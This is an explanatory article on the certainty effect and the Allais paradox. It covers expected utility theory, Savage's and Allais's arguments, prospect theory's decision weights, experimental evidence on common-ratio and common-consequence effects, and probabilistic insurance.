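# The certainty effect, the Allais paradox and zero-risk bias

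## Allais's two pairs of gambles and the rule they break

The certainty effect is the tendency to give an outcome extra weight because it is certain. Economists and psychologists study it as part of choice under risk, which concerns how people choose between prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. Zero-risk bias is a related tendency to eliminate one part of a risk when another option would reduce the total risk more. The oldest well-known evidence for the certainty effect is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952 and published in 1953.

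The paradox is easier to follow after answering it. The first choice is between:

- Gamble 1: 1 million for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice, separate from the first, is between:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of 1 million, otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of 5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4, although Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko call the pattern fragile in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*. In the first choice, a 1% risk of ending with nothing seems too high when a fortune is guaranteed. In the second, a 10% chance of winning looks much like an 11% chance, and the prize is five times as large. Mongin (2019) records in *The Allais paradox* that Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. Each choice looks sensible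 alone, but together they contradict expected utility theory, whatever value the person puts on the money.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the outcome counts in a person's choices. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and under the theory a person should choose the prospect with the highest expected utility. Utility need not rise in proportion to money, so a fifth million may add much less utility than the first.

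The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from more basic conditions on preference in 1947. In Mongin's statement of the result, a person's choices fit some utility function exactly when their preferences form a consistent ranking, are continuous in a technical sense and satisfy the independence axiom. Under that axiom, if A is preferred to B, then A mixed with any third prospect is preferred to B mixed with the same prospect in the same proportion. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo. If a coin toss will decide whether they get the holiday or a bicycle, they should still choose Rome as the holiday, because the bicycle is the same either way.

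Write u(0), u(1m) and u(5m) for the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means:

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides leaves:

0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0)

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means:

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves:

0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m)

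Both choices therefore turn on the same comparison, and someone who takes Gambles 1 and 4 has answered it in opposite ways.

Risk aversion cannot explain choosing Gambles 1 and 4. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person's utility rises more and more slowly as money increases, but no utility function makes both of those gambles the better choice. With u(0) set at 0 and u(1m) at 1, a person should choose Gambles 2 and 4 if u(5m) is above 1.1, and Gambles 1 and 3 if it is below 1.1, as it is for someone extremely cautious about money.

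Each gamble can be split into an 11% part and an 89% part. Let L be a prospect with 10 chances in 11 of 5 million and 1 chance in 11 of nothing. Gamble 1 is then an 11% chance of 1 million plus an 89% chance of 1 million, and Gamble 2 is an 11% chance of L plus an 89% chance of 1 million. Gambles 3 and 4 keep the same 11% parts but replace the 89% chance of 1 million with an 89% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, the shared 89% part should not affect the choice, so the person is choosing between 1 million and L in both pairs. A preference that reverses when one shared outcome replaces another is called a common-consequence effect.

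The split also relies on the assumption that people treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin points out that we cannot tell from the choices alone whether a person has broken the independence axiom or this assumption. Most theorists blame the axiom, partly because doing so makes it easier to build rival theories.

Allais also devised a problem that scales down the probabilities instead of changing a shared outcome. Later theorists simplified his example to two choices. The first is between x for certain and a larger prize y with probability p. The second multiplies both winning probabilities by the same fraction r, so it is between x with probability r and y with probability rp. With u(0) set at 0, the first choice compares u(x) with p·u(y), and the second compares r·u(x) with rp·u(y). The factor r cancels, so a person who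 takes x in the first choice should also take x in the second. Switching to y is called a common-ratio effect.

Yudkowsky's online essay *The Allais Paradox* (2008) uses a problem of this form, with r equal to 0.34. The first choice is between $24,000 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of $27,000. The second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. He writes that most people take the certain $24,000 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second.

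### The Paris conference

Allais built these problems for an argument about rationality. In May 1952 France's national research centre held a conference on risk in Paris, where most of the American participants defended expected utility and a small French group led by Allais attacked it. Mongin, who studied the proceedings, found that hardly anyone there defended the theory as a description of behaviour. The economist Paul Samuelson entirely gave up the claim that it described behaviour and defended it as a norm. Allais agreed that real people did not follow the theory, and questioned whether a rational person should.

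During a lunch break, Allais put two hypothetical choices to the American statistician Leonard Savage, who was presenting his own axioms for expected utility at the conference. Savage's answers broke one of those axioms, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Later in 1952, Allais put the problem to correspondents and seminar members by questionnaire. Of the answers he analysed, 46% went against the theory, but he did not release that figure until 1979.

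### Savage's tickets

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, admits to having chosen Gambles 1 and 4 at once and to still feeling drawn to both. He then redrew the problem as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, using prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
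| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is any of numbers 12 to 100, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 2, and Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 4. Each choice therefore matters only for tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4, so both choices depend on whether the person would trade an outright $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage found that he would keep the $500,000. He therefore stayed with Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

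He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because a total of $2,228.41 hardly looks different. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

The reasoning draws on Savage's sure-thing principle. Savage gave the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win an election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win. Under the principle, he should buy it without waiting for the result.

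Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had picked a convenient arrangement of tickets, and Mongin agrees. If the ten winning tickets of Gamble 4 move from numbers 2–11 to numbers 91–100, every probability stays the same, but striking out the shared tickets no longer leaves two identical choices. So Savage needed a further premise, that the numbering of the tickets is irrelevant. The objection is weaker against someone who accepts that premise, because if only probabilities matter, the two versions of Gamble 4 are equally good and Savage's table can represent both.

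Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage reasoned his way out of a conflict by his own standards, but deny that this entitles outsiders to treat other people's Allais choices as errors. Knowing that two preferences conflict is not enough to tell which one to correct. Savage decided by consulting his taste about the eleven tickets, and someone with a different taste would have kept Gamble 4 and given up the sure $500,000.

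### Security as a reason

Allais thought that choosing Gambles 1 and 4 needed no correction. Under his abstract definition, a rational person ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and does not prefer a prospect that offers lower chances of doing well. These choices break none of those conditions. He also argued that a very prudent person may value the guarantee in Gamble 1 for itself, and then accept more risk when choosing between Gambles 3 and 4, neither of which offers a guarantee.

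His other reason was that chances can complement each other. Eleven chances in 100 of a million can be worth more when the remaining 89 also bring a million, because together they make the million certain, than when the remaining 89 bring nothing. When Savage strikes out the shared column, he assumes that chances don't complement each other in this way, which is the point in dispute.

Georges Morlat, another of the French critics, gave the Paris conference an example in which neither option is certain. The first choice is between a 1% chance of death by guillotine, with a small cash prize for survivors, and a 2% chance of death with a 50% chance of a million francs. The second choice has the same difference in prizes, but the risks of death are 49% and 50%. Many people Morlat asked accepted the extra percentage point of risk only in the second choice. People seem to value a one-point reduction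 in risk more when it leaves them nearly safe than when it falls in the middle of the scale.

Mongin judges that Allais's reasons are a genuine defence of choosing Gambles 1 and 4 against the charge of irrationality, but that they do not show that choosing Gambles 1 and 3 is a mistake.

### Regret and the description of outcomes

Another defence keeps the axiom and redescribes the outcomes. A person who wins nothing on Gamble 2 has given up a sure million, whereas a person who wins nothing on Gamble 4 would probably have won nothing on Gamble 3 either. If "nothing, after refusing a sure million" is worse than plain "nothing", the two inequalities no longer contain the same u(0), and the contradiction disappears. But the regret must be severe. Suppose u(0) is 0, u(1m) is 1 and u(5m) is 1.2. Gamble 4 then beats Gamble 3, but Gamble 1 beats Gamble 2 only if the regretted nothing has a utility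 below −1. The drop from plain nothing to regretted nothing would then be larger than the gain from plain nothing to a million.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) formalize this idea in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. Utility in their model depends on both what a person receives and what the rejected option would have paid. They prove that preferences over these fuller outcomes can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms even when the same person's preferences over money alone violate them. They apply the method to a common-ratio problem, in which people choose first between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. One of their regret formulas produces the usual switch, but with a setting at which missing a sure $3,000 feels like losing about $8,100.

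Their calculation assumes that the two gambles have independent draws, but in Savage's table one draw decides both. A person who holds either Gamble 2 or Gamble 4 and draws ticket 1 misses out on exactly $500,000, so regret is equal in the two cases and cannot explain a switch. In 1968 the decision researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon ran a version laid out on Savage's plan, with 100 balls in an urn. About 40% of his subjects still showed the pattern at first, so regret can be at most part of the explanation.

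Redescription also weakens the independence axiom if any felt difference is enough to make two outcomes distinct. As Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Money-Pump Arguments*, every supposed violation of a rationality requirement then vanishes under a finer description, and the axiom forbids almost nothing. Savage had already warned that strained reinterpretation could make the theory tautological. To limit redescription, Gustafsson proposes that outcomes count as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. The argument then depends on whether a rational person may care about regret, which the axiom cannot settle.

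### Can someone exploit the pattern?

Yudkowsky argues that people with Allais preferences can lose money because of them. In his game, someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends with no prize if the number is above 34. Otherwise, the payment depends on the setting of a switch at 12:05. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000.

The switch starts at A. Before noon, the player has a choice between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000, prefers the larger prize, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die shows 12, so the choice is now between $24,000 for certain and $27,000 with a small risk of nothing. The player pays another penny to move the switch back to A, and has now spent two cents to leave it where it started.

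A reader of the essay replied, correctly for the game as described, that anyone who foresaw the second payment would never make the first. The foresighted player leaves the switch at A and keeps both pennies, but ends up with the prospect that seemed worse before noon. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard money pump against cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), but he builds revised sequences of offers that exploit even people who plan ahead. He argues that there are also compelling money pumps against people who violate independence.

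These arguments assume what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which means that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the person can still reach from there. Under this assumption, the player at 12:01 must ignore the 66 numbers that would have ended the game. Someone who rejects the assumption can decide on B before noon and stick to it, because B was part of the best overall plan.

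Allais took a similar position in Paris. Samuelson had argued that a branch of a lottery that does not happen cannot affect the value of the branch that does. Allais answered that this argument looks at the choice after some of the uncertainty has been resolved, whereas the person chooses beforehand, when all the chances still have to be considered together. The money pump relies on separability, which plays much the same role as the independence axiom, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Allais's doubts about the axiom. They do still have to explain why a person should stick to a plan when they would now rather do something else.

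### Do people change their minds?

If Savage's experience were typical, people who saw the argument for independence would revise their choices. Mongin describes several early experiments that tested this. MacCrimmon showed business people written arguments for each side and then interviewed them, and they moved towards the axiom. But an interviewer who means only to explain an argument may persuade people of it.

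In 1974, instead of interviewing subjects, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave each one the argument against his or her own choice and then asked for the choices again. Of the 29 subjects, 17 ended with the Allais pattern. Another 39 people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher but to choose in line with expected utility. In another study that year, by Herbert Moskowitz, subjects discussed the problem among themselves. Their choices shifted towards expected utility, though a significant proportion kept the paradoxical choices.

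MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson (1979) asked 19 people to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. On average, they rated a rule of preferring certainty above the rules behind expected utility. In the common-consequence problems, even the ten people whose choices fitted expected utility perfectly rated its rules below the certainty rule. These samples are too small to prove much, but the ratings count against the idea that people drop the pattern once they understand the axiom.

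A much larger recent study approaches the question without relying on persuasion. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, the person's own aims and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. They applied three tests to the common-ratio effect:

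- Characterization assessment checks whether people misunderstood the facts of the problem. It gave no reason to count the effect as improvable.
- Pattern matching checks whether the same pattern appears in similar tasks without risk, where it is plainly a mistake. It did appear, so by this test the effect is improvable.
- Decision confidence treats choices that people feel unsure about as suspect. By this test the improvable choices were the ones that did not show the effect.

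The researchers then looked into the disagreement and found that people often reported low confidence because they did not know whether the gamble would pay off or because they found the options about equally good. Neither reason is a sign of a bad decision. The matching pattern in the risk-free tasks came largely from people who mistook those tasks for risky ones. Among people who understood the tasks, the pattern shrank sharply, while the common-ratio effect in real gambles stayed strong.

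The check for misunderstanding is therefore the most trustworthy of the three when it finds a fault. But it missed a substantial share of the mistakes in the risk-free tasks, where the right answer is known, so some common-ratio choices may still be errors that it cannot detect.

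## Kahneman and Tversky's certainty effect and the dispute over its strength

Allais used sums so large that few people will ever choose between them. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) found the same pattern with ordinary amounts of money, named the certainty effect and proposed a theory to explain it.

Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university faculty in Israel booklets of up to a dozen hypothetical choices. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month. Respondents answered anonymously and were told that there was no correct answer. The order of the problems varied between booklets. Groups in Stockholm and Michigan answered some of the problems and gave essentially the same results. Kahneman and Tversky defended the use of hypothetical choices by arguing that laboratory gambles for real money were small, contrived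 and repetitive, and that people often know how they would behave in a real choice.

| Problem | Safer option | Chose it | Riskier option | Chose it | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 82% | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% | 72 |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% | 72 |
| 3 | 3,000 for certain | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% | 95 |
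| 4 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% | 95 |
| 5 | One-week tour of England for certain | 78% | 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy | 22% | 72 |
| 6 | 10% chance of the one-week tour | 33% | 5% chance of the three-week tour | 67% | 72 |
| 7 | 90% chance of 3,000 | 86% | 45% chance of 6,000 | 14% | 66 |
| 8 | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 27% | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 73% | 66 |

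Problems 1 and 2 are a version of Allais's gambles. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in Problem 1 produces Problem 2, so the switch is a common-consequence effect. Kahneman and Tversky report that 61% of people made the majority choice in both problems. That figure can't be quite right, because only 18% departed from the majority in Problem 1 and 17% in Problem 2, which means at least 65% must have made the majority choice in both. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the same discrepancy when they reconstructed the individual answers, and suggest it came from rounding or a reporting error. On either figure, most people contradicted expected utility theory.

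Problems 3 and 4 show a common-ratio effect. Problem 4 divides both of Problem 3's winning probabilities by four, but the fall from 100% to 25% seems to matter more to people than the fall from 80% to 20%. Preferences switch in the same way between Problems 5 and 6, where the prizes are tours instead of money.

People's choices can also violate the independence axiom when no option is certain, as in Problems 7 and 8. In both problems, the riskier option offers twice the prize at half the chance. Most people chose the likelier prize when they had a good chance of winning, but the larger prize when they had almost no chance.

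### Certain losses

Problem 3′ turns the prizes of Problem 3 into losses. Of the same 95 people, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 58% preferred a 25% chance of losing 3,000 to a 20% chance of losing 4,000.

Certainty seems to make gains more attractive and losses worse. If people simply liked certainty, or disliked variation in outcomes, they would accept the certain loss, which is smaller on average and doesn't vary. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that most people are like Allais's prudent person, who values a guarantee for itself.

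The results for losses may depend on the money being hypothetical. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Laury and Holt in which caution over gains combined with risk-taking over losses was no longer the most common pattern when people had real money at stake.

### Decision weights

In prospect theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now. To value a prospect, they multiply the value of each gain or loss, v(x), by a decision weight, π(p), instead of by its probability, p. A prospect that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing is then worth π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y). Impossible outcomes have a weight of 0 and certain outcomes a weight of 1.

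Decision weights are distinct from beliefs about probability. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads half the time can still give a 50% chance of a prize less than half the weight of a certain prize.

The majority choice in Problem 1 means:

v(2,400) > π(0.66)v(2,400) + π(0.33)v(2,500)

Subtracting π(0.66)v(2,400) from both sides leaves:

[1 − π(0.66)]v(2,400) > π(0.33)v(2,500)

The majority choice in Problem 2 means:

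π(0.33)v(2,500) > π(0.34)v(2,400)

Together, these give [1 − π(0.66)]v(2,400) > π(0.34)v(2,400), and dividing by v(2,400) leaves:

π(0.66) + π(0.34) < 1

The two probabilities add up to 1, but their weights do not. Kahneman and Tversky call this property subcertainty.

Problems 3 and 4 put a condition on ratios of weights. Choosing the certain 3,000 means that v(3,000)/v(4,000) is greater than π(0.80). Choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 means that π(0.20)/π(0.25) is greater than v(3,000)/v(4,000). Since π(1) is 1, the two choices together require:

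π(0.20)/π(0.25) > π(0.80)/π(1)

In both ratios, the first probability is four fifths of the second. The weights must therefore be proportionally closer together when the probabilities are low. Problems 7 and 8 likewise require π(0.001)/π(0.002) to be greater than π(0.45)/π(0.90).

Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount and gives weights of 0.68 to an 80% chance, 0.29 to a 25% chance and 0.26 to a 20% chance. The 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 2,720 to them, so they take the certain 3,000. In Problem 4, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 870 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 1,040, so they choose the chance of 4,000.

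Kahneman and Tversky sketched a weighting function that lies above the true probability for very small chances and below it for most others. The function is fairly flat in the middle and steep near 0 and 1. They warned that it is erratic at the ends, because people may either neglect or exaggerate the difference between a very high probability and certainty.

The weights don't add up as probabilities do, so the formula can favour a prospect that is plainly worse than another. Kahneman and Tversky assume that people spot such prospects and reject them before weighing anything. Unlike Allais, they thought that departures from expected utility theory led to unacceptable inconsistencies, which people would normally correct once they noticed them. Tversky's 1974 study with Slovic gives little support to the claim that people make such corrections.

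### A certainty that depends on luck

Problem 10 is a game in two stages. The first stage has a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing. Players who get through it receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they must choose between these before the game starts.

A player who chooses the 3,000 has a 25% chance of getting it, and a player who chooses the 4,000 has a 20% chance, as in Problem 4. Yet 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000, compared with 35% in Problem 4. Apparently they ignored the first stage, which was the same for both options, and treated the 3,000 as certain even though they would get it only if they passed that stage.

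The majority choice in Problem 10 matches the one in Problem 3, as the independence axiom requires if people consider the second stage alone. These people violated the assumption that two-stage and one-stage lotteries are equivalent. In Yudkowsky's money pump, a player who sees the game in stages, as most people did in Problem 10, would leave the switch on the $24,000 and pay nothing.

### How often the effect appears

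Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed 81 experimental designs that tested the common-consequence effect. The standard effect appeared in 38 of them and no clear effect in 27. The other 16 showed the reverse, in which people who switch tend to take the gamble first and the safer option second. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), by the same team, examined 143 common-ratio designs and found the standard effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15.

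In the common-consequence experiments, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to show the Allais pattern when they saw plain lists of outcomes and probabilities than when they saw lotteries in stages or as frequencies. In a 1989 study by John Conlisk with hypothetical prizes in the millions, 44% of people showed the pattern in the standard version and 11% in a three-step version. Presenting the options in stages also changed people's choices in Problem 10.

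The pattern was also more common when the payoffs were larger and the middle prize was close to the top prize. Using hypothetical money seemed to raise its frequency by about 10 percentage points, but that estimate is less certain. Real prizes were usually small, which makes it hard to separate the effect of hypothetical money from the effect of payoff size. In a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller (2012) with small real prizes, only 6 of 74 people violated expected utility theory in either direction.

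How the probabilities are divided also matters. Compared with the certain prize, Allais's Gamble 2 moves 11 percentage points of probability away from the middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to nothing. In Problem 1, the split is 33 to 1. A lopsided split gives the two options in the second pair nearly equal chances of winning, such as 34% and 33%, so the larger prize looks better. With an even split, the second choice might be between a 20% chance of the middle prize and a 10% chance of the top one. In an experiment of this kind that Starmer ran in 1992, 9% of 124 people showed the Allais pattern and 27% showed the reverse.

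Problems 1 and 2 are a poor guide to how often the effect appears in other choices, because they combined plain lotteries, hypothetical money, prizes only 100 pounds apart and a very uneven split.

### Errors that look like the effect

People often choose differently when they face the same problem twice, and such errors can imitate a common-ratio effect. Suppose that someone's true preferences fit expected utility theory, but the probability that they choose the safer option is:

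1/(1 + e^−d)

Here d is the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one. This is the logistic formula, a common model of error. If d is 1 in the first pair, the person picks the safer option 73% of the time. Dividing both winning probabilities by four also divides d by four, to 0.25, and the person then picks the safer option 56% of the time.

If the errors in the two choices are independent, this person will switch from safe to risky 32% of the time and from risky to safe only 15% of the time. An experimenter might report a common-ratio effect, even though the person prefers the safer option in both pairs. For someone who prefers the riskier option by the same margins, the share of safer choices rises from 27% to 44%, which looks like the reverse effect.

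To get around this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people online for valuations. With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, people would first state the certain amount they value as much as an 80% chance of 4,000. They would then state the amount for which a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory the two amounts should be equal, and a common-ratio preference would make the second larger. The researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same people paired choices, and showed how errors could produce the common-ratio effect in people who lacked the preference.

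### Counting only majority reversals

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that choices can still settle the question if the test is stricter. They count a common-ratio effect only when the majority preference reverses. In the logistic example, the share choosing the safer option drops towards 50% but never below it, whereas in Problems 3 and 4 it fell from 80% to 35%. By their test, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 data, both figures are 10%.

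Random error could still produce a majority reversal in a group whose members have different preferences. Suppose two thirds prefer the safer options but choose at random in the second pair, while the other third always take the riskier ones. The safer share then falls from 67% to 33%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that if a test allows for noise this flexible, almost no data can count against expected utility theory. In their simulated experiments on a chooser who followed prospect theory, the test that allowed for such noise detected the departure from expected utility in fewer than 0.1% of experiments, while the majority test detected it in 97%.

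They also doubt that averaging valuations removes the effect of errors. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of money, so an 80% chance of 100 has an expected utility of 8 and is worth a certain 64. If the person misjudges the expected utility by 1 in either direction, the stated amounts are 49 and 81, which average 65. When both probabilities are divided by four, the person states the amount that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of 100. The same error now has four times the effect on the utility of the stated amount, so the answers are 16 and 144, which average 80. Errors alone can therefore produce what looks like a common-ratio effect, but larger errors in the first task could hide a real one. McGranaghan and colleagues recognized this problem and also compared how often each of the two valuations was larger. That comparison avoids the distortion from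 averaging but relies on assumptions about how the errors in the two tasks are related.

The amounts and probabilities also matter, because a person can switch preference only if the first choice is fairly close. If the certain amount is far above or below the gamble's average payoff, even someone with strongly distorted weights will take the safer option both times or gamble both times. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a prospect-theory chooser facing 3,645 combinations of amounts and probabilities and found a common-ratio reversal in only 383, all with a certain amount within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. Kahneman and Tversky's certain 3,000 is 6% below the gamble's average of 3,200.

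The 2024 study covered a much wider range of values, so its low rate is compatible with prospect theory. The reverse effects were equally common and are harder to explain this way, because the simulated chooser produced none.

### Repeated choices and response times

In a Zurich experiment reported in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tried to separate each person's preferences from errors. They had 115 students make each of 18 choices 11 times and recorded how long they took. One choice, picked at random, determined payment. The students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

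The method relies on the finding that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Suppose that, within any given time limit, a student has chosen A at least as often as B, and more often for some limits. Then any model from a very broad family must give A the higher utility if it fits the student's data, however the errors are distributed. The data met this condition for one option or the other in almost 90% of cases.

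Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that between 9% and 14% of students preferred the gamble when the other option was certain. After they scaled down the probabilities, between 52% and 65% preferred the riskier option. One of their problems used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, with a choice between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs. For the common-consequence effect, two of the three sets of problems showed a significant shift in the expected direction and the third showed none. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that errors could have produced the earlier results, but errors cannot account for the reversals they found.

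### Where the two effects part

In February 2026 the team behind the valuation study published a broader test, which measured both effects in the same people. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, show that three choices are enough:

- $27 for certain, or a 90% chance of $35.
- $27 for certain, or a 9% chance of $35 and a 90% chance of $27.
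- A 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35.

The first and third choices form a common-ratio problem, and the second and third form a common-consequence problem. The researchers gave 2,102 people problems of this kind with 20 combinations of probabilities, and collected both valuations and choices.

Both effects appeared near the classic values, even in the valuations. The common-ratio effect grew as the researchers scaled the probabilities down further, and vanished when the scaled-down probabilities were at least half the originals. The common-consequence effect depended on the gamble's chance of winning in the first choice: it was small and positive at 80% and 90%, but strongly reversed at 30% and 50%. Blavatskyy and colleagues' review found reverse effects with an even split of probabilities, which corresponds to the 50% chance here.

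Earlier researchers had seldom looked there. Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities were used in 48 of the 143 common-ratio designs, and Allais's in 34 of the 81 common-consequence designs. On average, the standard pattern was 17 percentage points more common than the reverse in the designs with Allais's probabilities, but 3 points less common in the other common-consequence designs.

Standard versions of prospect theory predict both effects at every combination of probabilities, so these results count against the usual weighting function as a general account. They also count against a general preference for certainty. In one set of problems, people on average valued $15 for certain about the same as a 50% chance of $38. Their average valuations implied that they would prefer a mixture of the two to either one, even though the mixture, an 80% chance of $15 and a 10% chance of $38, left a 10%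 chance of nothing. People also differed widely, and even near the classic values, only 29% of the sets of valuations showed both effects.

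## Insurance that might not pay

Insurance is probably the closest thing to certainty that people regularly buy. Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people would accept probabilistic insurance, a cheaper policy with a known chance of not paying a valid claim.

In their Problem 9, 95 Stanford students imagined considering insurance for some property against damage such as fire or theft, and finding full cover barely worth its price. The insurer also offers a policy for half the usual premium. If damage occurs on an odd day of the month, the customer pays the other half and the insurer covers the whole loss. If it occurs on an even day, the insurer refunds the premium and the customer bears the loss. Most of the students (80%) said they would not buy this policy. Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse person in their position should buy it.

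### Why a risk-averse person should accept

Let w be the person's wealth, x the possible loss, p its probability and y the full premium. If full cover is barely worth its price, having it is exactly as good as having no insurance:

u(w − y) = p·u(w − x) + (1 − p)·u(w)

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set u(w − x) at 0 and u(w) at 1. Then u(w − y) = 1 − p. The half-price policy has three possible outcomes:

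- No damage, with probability 1 − p, leaves w − y/2.
- Damage on an odd day, with probability p/2, leaves w − y.
- Damage on an even day, with probability p/2, leaves w − x.

The policy is better than full cover if:

(1 − p)·u(w − y/2) + (p/2)(1 − p) > 1 − p

Dividing by 1 − p and rearranging leaves:

u(w − y/2) > 1 − p/2

The amount w − y/2 is halfway between w and w − y, whose utilities average 1 − p/2. A risk-averse person's utility at the halfway point is above that average, so the inequality holds.

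Comparing the half-price policy with a coin toss between full cover and no cover leads to the same result. If the customer finds full cover and no cover equally good, the independence axiom implies that the toss is as good as either. If there is damage, the policy and the toss offer the same chances. If there is no damage, a risk-averse customer prefers the policy, because paying half the premium for certain is less risky than a 50% chance of paying all of it.

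The proof depends on the refund, because without it a loss on an even day would leave the customer with less than w − x. It also depends on the customer being indifferent at the start, which makes u(w − y) equal to 1 − p. A customer who instead thinks full cover is a bargain can consistently refuse to give up half of it.

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people value halving the probability of a loss less than eliminating the half that remains. But the students had to imagine being undecided about full cover, and some may instead have answered from their own view that insurance is a good buy. The odd-and-even rule is also strange. Kahneman and Tversky granted that the problem might look contrived, but pointed out that people often pay to make a loss less likely without ruling it out, for example by installing a burglar alarm or replacing old tyres.

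### A 1% chance of no payment

In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) dropped the refund because a bankrupt or fraudulent insurer is unlikely to return premiums. They also asked people the most they would pay for each policy (their willingness to pay), so nobody had to imagine being undecided.

In one study, 86 Stanford students imagined owning a house that would cost $125,000 to replace and had a 1 in 200 chance of catching fire each year. They were willing to pay a median of $700 a year for full cover. The students then considered an identical policy with a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay after a fire. The company would draw a two-digit number at random and refuse the claim if it matched the last two digits of the customer's social security number. The median amount they would pay for this policy was $500 a year.

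Under expected utility theory, the price people are willing to pay should fall by only about $7. The cheaper policy removes 99% of the chance of an uninsured fire. In the theory, the benefit of reducing a probability is proportional to the reduction, and for a premium this small, the utility lost by paying is nearly proportional to the amount. The policy should therefore be worth about 99% of $700. Wakker and colleagues calculated a price of $692.9952 using a logarithmic utility function fitted to the $700 answer.

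More extreme risk aversion barely changes the result. Across the 20 utility functions tested, including some in which an extra dollar mattered 1,000 times as much after the loss as before it, the lowest price for the policy with a 1% default risk was 98.6% of the price of full cover. The result also holds when full cover is worth more to the person than it costs. In one example, someone who pays $400 for such cover would find the policy with the default risk equally attractive at $395.12.

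Wakker and colleagues found similar reductions in other groups:

| People | What they insured | Full cover | With a 1% chance of no payment | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 Stanford students | $125,000 house | $700 | $500 | 71% |
| The same students | $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 | 69% |
| 144 university students | Car | $100 | $70 | 70% |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 | 75% |

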